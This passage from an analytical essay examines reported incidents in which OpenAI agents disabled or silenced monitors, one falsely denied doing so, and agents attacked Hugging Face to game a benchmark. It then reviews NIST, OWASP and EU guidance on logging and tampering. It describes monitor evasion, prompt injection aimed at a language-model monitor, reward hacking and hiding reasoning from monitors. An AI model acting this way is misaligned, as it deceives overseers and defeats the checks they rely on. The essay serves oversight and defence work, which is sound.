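Over-literal instruction following explains the Sol case fairly well. "Don't post anything on Slack" could be read to include automatic alerts, and a careless employee might make the same mistake. However, the agent had first read the rule correctly, and its subagent had warned it. The explanation works less well for Astra, which had been told never to disable the monitor and would have kept it in place by following that instruction literally. Astra may have given more weight to the request to copy the example, but that wouldn't explain why it weakened one instruction and not the other. Literal reading also doesn't explain the false answer to the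 user's question.

Reward-seeking means doing whatever seems likely to earn a high score, whether or not it is what the developers wanted. The best evidence for it comes from the Hugging Face intrusion. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had correctly answered 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that most agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating but believed the grader would check how they had found it, so many continued to attack Hugging Face. The grader didn't check this, so the extra work could not improve their scores.

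A similar motive could explain parts of the October cases. If a stalled monitor holds up a task, removing it helps to finish the task, and an agent that denies a mistake may expect its work to be accepted. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be what it calls "benign" over-persistence. It had written in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. But the evidence from July concerns a different model on nearly impossible tasks. Copying a program without removing its monitor doesn't seem especially difficult, and Astra could probably have satisfied the user by admitting the removal and putting the monitor back.

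The third possibility is that the models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify avoiding it. In both October cases, the agents considered whether to keep the safeguards and then found a reason to weaken them. Sol abandoned a correct conclusion, and Astra gave a false answer on the point that mattered for monitoring. But Sol left the monitor recording, which is odd if it was trying to leave no evidence. Press accounts of the two cases describe no hidden project that the agents were trying to protect, though an agent could have learned to avoid monitors without having one.

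It is also unclear how often agents wrongly remove other components. Suppose agents copy 10,000 programs and wrongly drop a component in 1% of cases, and one in 50 of the dropped components is a monitor. Two monitors would then be missing even if the agents treated monitors like any other code. A company that looks for monitoring failures will find those two and may never count the other 98 errors.

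The three explanations can also overlap. A model rewarded for finishing tasks could learn to avoid monitors if they often interrupted its tasks during training. A mixture of persistence and loose reading seems to me to fit the evidence so far at least as well as a specific tendency to avoid monitoring does, but the evidence doesn't rule that tendency out.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

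OpenAI plans to use paired tests, repeat runs from the same point in a transcript, and examine the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes text). Paired tests are useful because the explanations predict different results when one detail of the task changes:

| Change to the task | Over-literal reading | Reward-seeking | Avoidance of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
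| An equally inconvenient billing tool replaces the monitor | The agent removes it about as often | The agent removes it about as often | The agent removes it less often |
| The instruction clearly exempts the monitor | Removal mostly stops | Removal continues if the monitor gets in the way | Removal continues, with a different reason |
| The monitor no longer delays the task | Removal continues | Removal becomes rarer | Removal continues |
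| The user asks what the agent removed | The answer is usually honest | The answer is false when honesty seems costly | The answer is false mostly about monitors |

These are tendencies, and a real model could show several at once. Comparing the monitor with the billing tool is the most informative test for a possible bias against monitoring, provided both obstruct the task equally.

Such comparisons need many runs when the behaviour is rare. If agents removed monitors in 2% of runs and billing tools in 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Restarting runs from just before the decision can reduce that number. If the rates from that point were 40% and 20%, about 80 runs of each version would be enough. But a transcript chosen because something went wrong may be unusual, so researchers should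 also test points from ordinary runs.

Activations might help explain Astra's false answer. The OpenAI researcher quoted by The Vanguard USA says it "lied", while OpenAI's report says it "falsely claimed" not to have removed the monitor. Astra lied only if it represented the answer as false when it gave it. Because Astra had delegated the work, the removal may no longer have been in the text it was working from, which the transcript could show. If the removal was there, researchers could look for internal patterns that usually accompany false statements. Such a pattern would be evidence of deception, but not of its purpose.

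The agents' written reasoning is also useful, particularly when it runs against their interests. In July, one agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure because the task did not ask for that, so it evidently understood the limits of its task. It went ahead anyway after another agent posted "GO" on the message board and set a deadline. Other agents saw the same board, called the activity unethical and left, so whatever caused the behaviour did not affect every run equally.

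In an evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's harness and instructions. Clearer instructions could explain the drop, or the models could have behaved better because the setting looked more like one in which people would check their work. These explanations have very different consequences for monitoring, and the size of the drop doesn't distinguish them.

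The motives of newer models may be harder to study. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. If a model recognises that researchers are testing its attitude to monitors, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere, though bad behaviour is still informative.

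An operator can protect its alerts without knowing whether an agent misread an instruction or was trying to avoid monitoring. If the insurer stores its alert settings where the claims agent's credentials can't change them, the agent will fail to silence the alerts in either case.

### Cases that nobody publishes

A company usually decides what to disclose about an incident on its own systems. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes an episode that OpenAI had not disclosed. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published and promised a framework for reporting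 such behaviour.

The researchers had to infer who was responsible. According to TNW, about half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses. Anyone can choose such a name, and many other companies use the same cloud. OpenAI's acknowledgement was much stronger evidence, but it came only after outsiders had found the posts. Outsiders probably wouldn't have found them if the agents had used a private service instead of a public wiki.

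Outside evaluations can still leave the public with incomplete information. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61 pages of findings, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Keeping details of unrepaired flaws private is reasonable, but readers of the summary can't tell whether a detail was left out because it would help an attacker or because it would embarrass the company.

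Case reports also rarely include the number of runs without incident. SecurityBrief New Zealand gives partial figures for an earlier five-month period, when OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, or one per 20,000 runs if there were 20 million runs. Many of those conversations were deliberate tests. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level. These figures suggest that detected problems were rare in that kind of work, but they don't cover unmonitored work, such as the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

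OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. This is a useful check because it compares two ways of finding the same problem. If employees had reported 30 interactions and the monitor had caught them all, its miss rate for problems of that kind would be below about 10% with 95% confidence. But employees tend to report what they can see. A subtle omission from a trace could escape both them and the monitor, and the estimate would not account for it.

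Successful tampering is even less likely to appear in case reports. Suppose 100 thefts of records and 20 secret alterations occur in a year, and companies discover 20% of the thefts but only 2% of the alterations. They would discover 20 thefts and, on average, 0.4 alterations, so thefts would appear 50 times as common as alterations when they were five times as common. A low detection rate for alterations is plausible, since the human panel that Dai and colleagues tested missed most of them.

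None of the cases here involves a vendor that rewrote a customer's trace, but this is weak evidence that vendors don't do it.

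## What official guidance, expert workshops and law assume

Published incidents rarely involve secret alterations, so a company deciding whom to guard against may also look to official guidance and the experts behind it. US agencies, a software-security organisation and the European Union have all addressed the records of AI systems, but most of their advice concerns AI agents and outside attackers. Much less of it covers tampering by the company that keeps the log.

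### What practitioners told NIST in 2025

Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 for the NIST report on monitoring deployed AI systems, published in March 2026. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. The team started its literature review with 23 papers and found more by following citations and participants' suggestions. It then sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the papers into six kinds of monitoring, including security and compliance.

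Fragmented logging is the only barrier the report lists for operational monitoring, which covers the infrastructure an AI system runs on. The insurer would face it when combining the harness's log with those of the router, the tool servers and the observability vendor, because the logs may use different formats and clocks.

Participants also complained that they couldn't see what outside applications did with their data. Suppliers sometimes have an honest reason to withhold this information. Pratt and Tanjaya, whom Rao and colleagues cite, point out that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. If the insurer asked the model provider for its copy of a payment order, the provider could give either reason, whether or not it had something to hide.

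One participant asked how anyone could trust a company's internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. The question comes close to treating the log-keeper as an adversary, but the report's lists of gaps and barriers don't include anyone who alters a log. The only listed barrier specific to security monitoring is that deceptive behaviour by the AI system is hard to detect.

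These findings show what practitioners worry about, but they can't show how often those problems occur. Participants made relatively few remarks about operational monitoring, perhaps because it works well or because few of the invitees run servers. Thirty complaints about lost log entries could come from thirty companies that each lose one entry a year or from thirty that each lose thousands. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to count failures across a known number of systems.

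### Evidence in vendors' hands

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, presents the findings of a workshop on managing AI incidents that more than 400 people attended on 14 May 2026. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a recent executive order told federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The term therefore doesn't imply that a system is smarter than people.

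ExecutiveGov reports from the workshop that investigators may be unable to reproduce an AI incident, because a system can produce different outputs under similar conditions. Suppose the insurer's agent orders a wrong payment in one run out of 50. Investigators who repeated the claim 20 times would have only about a 33% chance of seeing the error again, and even then they wouldn't know whether the original error had the same cause. The records of the first run may therefore be the only good evidence, and workshop participants asked for better ways to preserve them.

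Participants also wanted more detail about an agent's reasoning and actions, because conventional monitoring of networks, machines and accounts can miss a manipulated agent. But they recognised that keeping this detail conflicts with protecting sensitive information, according to MeriTalk.

Model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may control the technical records and the means to fix a fault. Buying through an intermediary, such as the insurer's router company, can make these even harder for the buyer to access.

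The participants proposed contracts with audit rights, duties to report incidents and commitments to provide evidence. For example, the insurer could require the router company to obtain the provider's copy of any disputed request within ten days. Withholding the copy would then be a breach of contract, but the insurer would still need to compare the copy with the harness's log to check whether someone had altered it before handing it over.

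NIST plans to update its incident-response guide and may revise its log-management guide, which could then cover evidence about models and the origin of data. It has set no deadlines, so companies signing contracts now have to write their own terms.

### When an agent's action is a "control incident"

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which contains ten voluntary practices. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

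They define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures must serve to limit the task or ensure human oversight, and they may be implicit. An action can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the operator. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

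"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. In a footnote, the agencies give two examples of instructed actions. One results from prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that the agent will read. The other is taken by a model that someone deliberately backdoored.

This makes sense if the purpose is to isolate cases where the agent itself departed from its task. In both examples, a person wanted the harmful behaviour and arranged for the agent to carry it out. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, where the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where a system or information is the target. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

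Some official guidance still applies to prompt injection despite the exclusion. The US definition of a cybersecurity incident already covers threats to the integrity, confidentiality and availability of information. If a fraudster's invoice contained a hidden instruction that led the insurer's AI agent to delete log entries, the insurer could treat the attack as a cybersecurity incident.

The two kinds of incident can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the agent silences an alert. If it followed an instruction in the invoice, the action was instructed. If it misread a rule against sending messages, the action was uninstructed and could be a control incident. The reviewer misses the alert either way, and investigators need the trace to find out which happened. If the trace doesn't include the invoice's text, an injection could look like the agent's own decision. A developer worried about its model's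 reputation would also have a motive to blame an unknown attacker.

Instructions between agents are also hard to classify. If one agent tells another to disable a monitor, the second has received an instruction, but not from the operator, and it is unclear whether the first agent is an "adversarial source". The most sensible approach is probably to treat the agents as a single group and count the action as uninstructed if no person outside the group directed it.

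### What the practices ask of monitors

Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green summarise all ten practices in the National Law Review. Operators should prevent agents from accessing or interfering with monitoring processes and logs. They should also attack their own monitors to find weaknesses, and treat any model output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it.

That last recommendation matters for the insurer because its monitor is a language model. The monitor reads the invoice as part of the trace, so a hidden instruction in the invoice could target the monitor as well as the agent. For instance, it could direct the monitor to report no problems. The trace would be complete and unaltered, and anyone who read it could find the instruction, but no alert would have prompted the reviewer to look.

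The practices also call for tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did. After an incident, operators should preserve rejected actions and tool calls as far as the investigation requires. SWE-agent's saved records would not meet this standard because they left out the replies the harness rejected. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family than the agent's should cross-check them, which also helps protect against an insider at one developer.

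According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, control failures, and monitor outages or tampering. Including outages makes sense because an operator may not know at first whether a monitor has crashed or been disabled. A working shutdown also keeps an agent from finishing a task sooner by disabling a monitor that slows it down.

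If the agent shuts down whenever its monitor fails, the insurer would pay no claims during the outage. A monitor that works 99.9% of the time is out of service for almost nine hours a year, and anyone able to crash it could stop payments on purpose. The insurer could reduce both problems by letting the agent keep reading files and drafting letters during an outage, but not move money.

A shutdown policy also has to test whether alerts reach a person. In one of the October cases at OpenAI, the agent silenced the alerts while the monitor kept recording. A check that only confirmed the monitor was running would have passed. The insurer could instead send a test alert through the whole pipeline every hour and stop payments if no person confirms receiving it.

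### Checks before a restart

Under the practices, operators should rebuild the system from verified copies of the model weights, harness code and tool settings before restarting an agent. They should then confirm that the monitors, logging, network restrictions, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work. They should also verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did, and document the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

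Replaying an incident is a fairly weak test because engineers will have designed the new controls with that incident in mind. If the insurer adds a rule that flags payments to the account ending in 31, the rule will catch the replayed payment but not a false invoice with a different account number. Testing variations of the incident would provide better evidence.

For incidents during training, the practices recommend recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect. Suppose developers penalise a model in training whenever a monitor flags its written reasoning. The model might learn to leave out the incriminating reasoning while still taking the same action. The monitor would then raise fewer alerts even though the problem was no smaller.

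All these measures protect the records well against an agent, but the organisation that runs the agent still keeps the logs and decides when to restart. The practices provide some checks on that organisation by recommending independent outside auditors and asking it to share timelines and transcripts with affected parties. An affected company could compare a transcript with its own server logs, as investigators did after the Hugging Face intrusion. These checks are weaker when an incident affected nobody outside the organisation, because there may be no second set of records.

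### Do the practices neglect the victims?

The main criticism of the practices is that they serve AI laboratories and neglect the companies that the laboratories' agents harm. The co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a cloud-security company, makes this argument in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and that about half reached an outside party. None of those victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time. His own unofficial tally is over 80 incidents.

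His strongest point is that sharing transcripts with a victim is much less useful if the victim no longer has logs to compare them with. Many companies delete logs after about 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, which would leave a company with that retention period only six days to save its first relevant entries. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach of three companies, and by then such entries would have been gone for about a month.

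He also objects that the practices recommend monitoring the model, harness, host and network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. The systems that manage those accounts keep their own logs, which the agent doesn't write. The insurer could use such a log to find out when "claims-agent" logged in to the payments server, even if the harness had lost the trace.

The criticism is only partly fair. The agencies state whom the practices are for, and victims would benefit from the recommended notices and transcripts. His complaint about prompt injection is weaker because older guidance on cybersecurity incidents can cover it. He has a commercial interest, since Mitiga sells security services to the kind of company he says the practices neglect. Even so, a victim can't rely on a voluntary notice from a laboratory that may not yet know what its agent did. Companies that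 never run an AI agent may need to keep their server logs longer than 90 days.

### Repudiation and overloaded reviewers

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, has written guidance for people who build and defend AI agents. Version 1.1 of its *Agentic AI* (2025) lists 17 threats, including "repudiation and untraceability". Repudiation means denying an action when no record can prove otherwise. OWASP defines the threat as occurring when nobody can trace or account for an agent's actions because of insufficient logging or opaque decisions.

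OWASP illustrates the threat with three hypothetical scenarios. In the first, an attacker exploits weaknesses in a financial system's logging so that records of unauthorised transactions are missing or incomplete. In the second, an attacker triggers a security agent's actions in ways that leave few log entries. In the third, the logging of an agent in a regulated industry keeps failing, so its records are incomplete and nobody can verify whether it followed the rules. These scenarios are useful for testing a design, but they are not evidence of how common such failures are.

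The recommended defence is to sign the agent's logs and make them immutable. The tests on aider showed that these measures don't help if the harness itself writes a false entry, so a receipt signed by the payments server would be better evidence.

Two of OWASP's other threats affect the records without altering any entry. One is impersonation, where an attacker performs sensitive actions under another user's identity and leaves that user liable. If a thief used a claims handler's account to request the €8,400 payment, the log would accurately record the account, but an investigator could wrongly blame the handler.

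The other is an attack on the last step of the monitoring pipeline. An attacker can overwhelm human reviewers with requests until they approve actions hastily. Suppose the insurer's reviewer can examine 40 alerts a day and an attacker triggers 400 false ones. If the reviewer picks alerts at random, a genuine alert has about a 10% chance of being examined that day. Combining similar alerts would help more than storing the log more securely.

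### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on the market and supervise its use.

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. This provider may be a different company from the model provider. Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can set a different period.

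These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The insurer may never have to follow them for its claims agent, because the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but doesn't mention household claims.

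Six months would cover the delays that Mitiga's co-founder describes. However, the duty applies only to the AI system's logs, so a victim that ran no such system wouldn't have to keep its server logs for that long. A company also has to keep logs only if they are "under its control". If a deployer uses an agent that another company hosts, it may control no logs, and then only the provider would have to keep them.

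None of the three articles requires logs to be protected from the company that keeps them, and none calls for signatures, outside copies or any other way to detect changes. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, but a company is authorised to handle its own logs. A provider must give authorities access to its logs on request, but they would be reading the provider's version and could check it only against records from elsewhere.

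The Act instead relies on penalties. A company that answers an authority's request with false or misleading information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover (whichever is higher, for large companies). The fine could strongly deter a company that expected to get caught, but the logging duties make getting caught more likely only when a second company keeps its own copy of the logs.

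### Which adversaries the documents cover

In the table, "named" means that the document or its published summaries describe the threat. "Implied" means that a recommendation or duty would help against the threat but does not identify it as one.

| Source | Outside attacker | AI agent | Vendor that withholds records | Log-keeper that alters its own records | Failure with no adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
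| Rao and colleagues | Named | Named | Implied | Implied | Named |
| NIST, May 2026 workshop | Named | Named | Implied | Implied | Named |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Named, but as a separate kind of incident | Named | Implied | Implied | Named |
| OWASP | Named | Named | Omitted | Implied | Named |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Omitted | Implied | Implied | Omitted | Implied |

Some of the "implied" entries are debatable. For example, OWASP recommends immutable logs for regulatory compliance, and such logs would help against a company that wanted to mislead its regulator. But OWASP's scenarios involve attackers and faulty logging, not a company that rewrites its own log.

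The US documents aren't independent of each other, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The October practices build on the May workshop and received comments from members of a NIST consortium's task group. OWASP also drew on earlier work by NIST. If the same experts overlooked a threat in one document, they could easily have overlooked it in the next.

Guidance that helps an organisation handle incidents naturally treats that organisation as the defender, so it does not show that experts consider dishonest log-keepers rare. A customer who relies on the organisation's logs, or a company harmed by the organisation's AI agent, needs a threat model in which the organisation itself may be the adversary.
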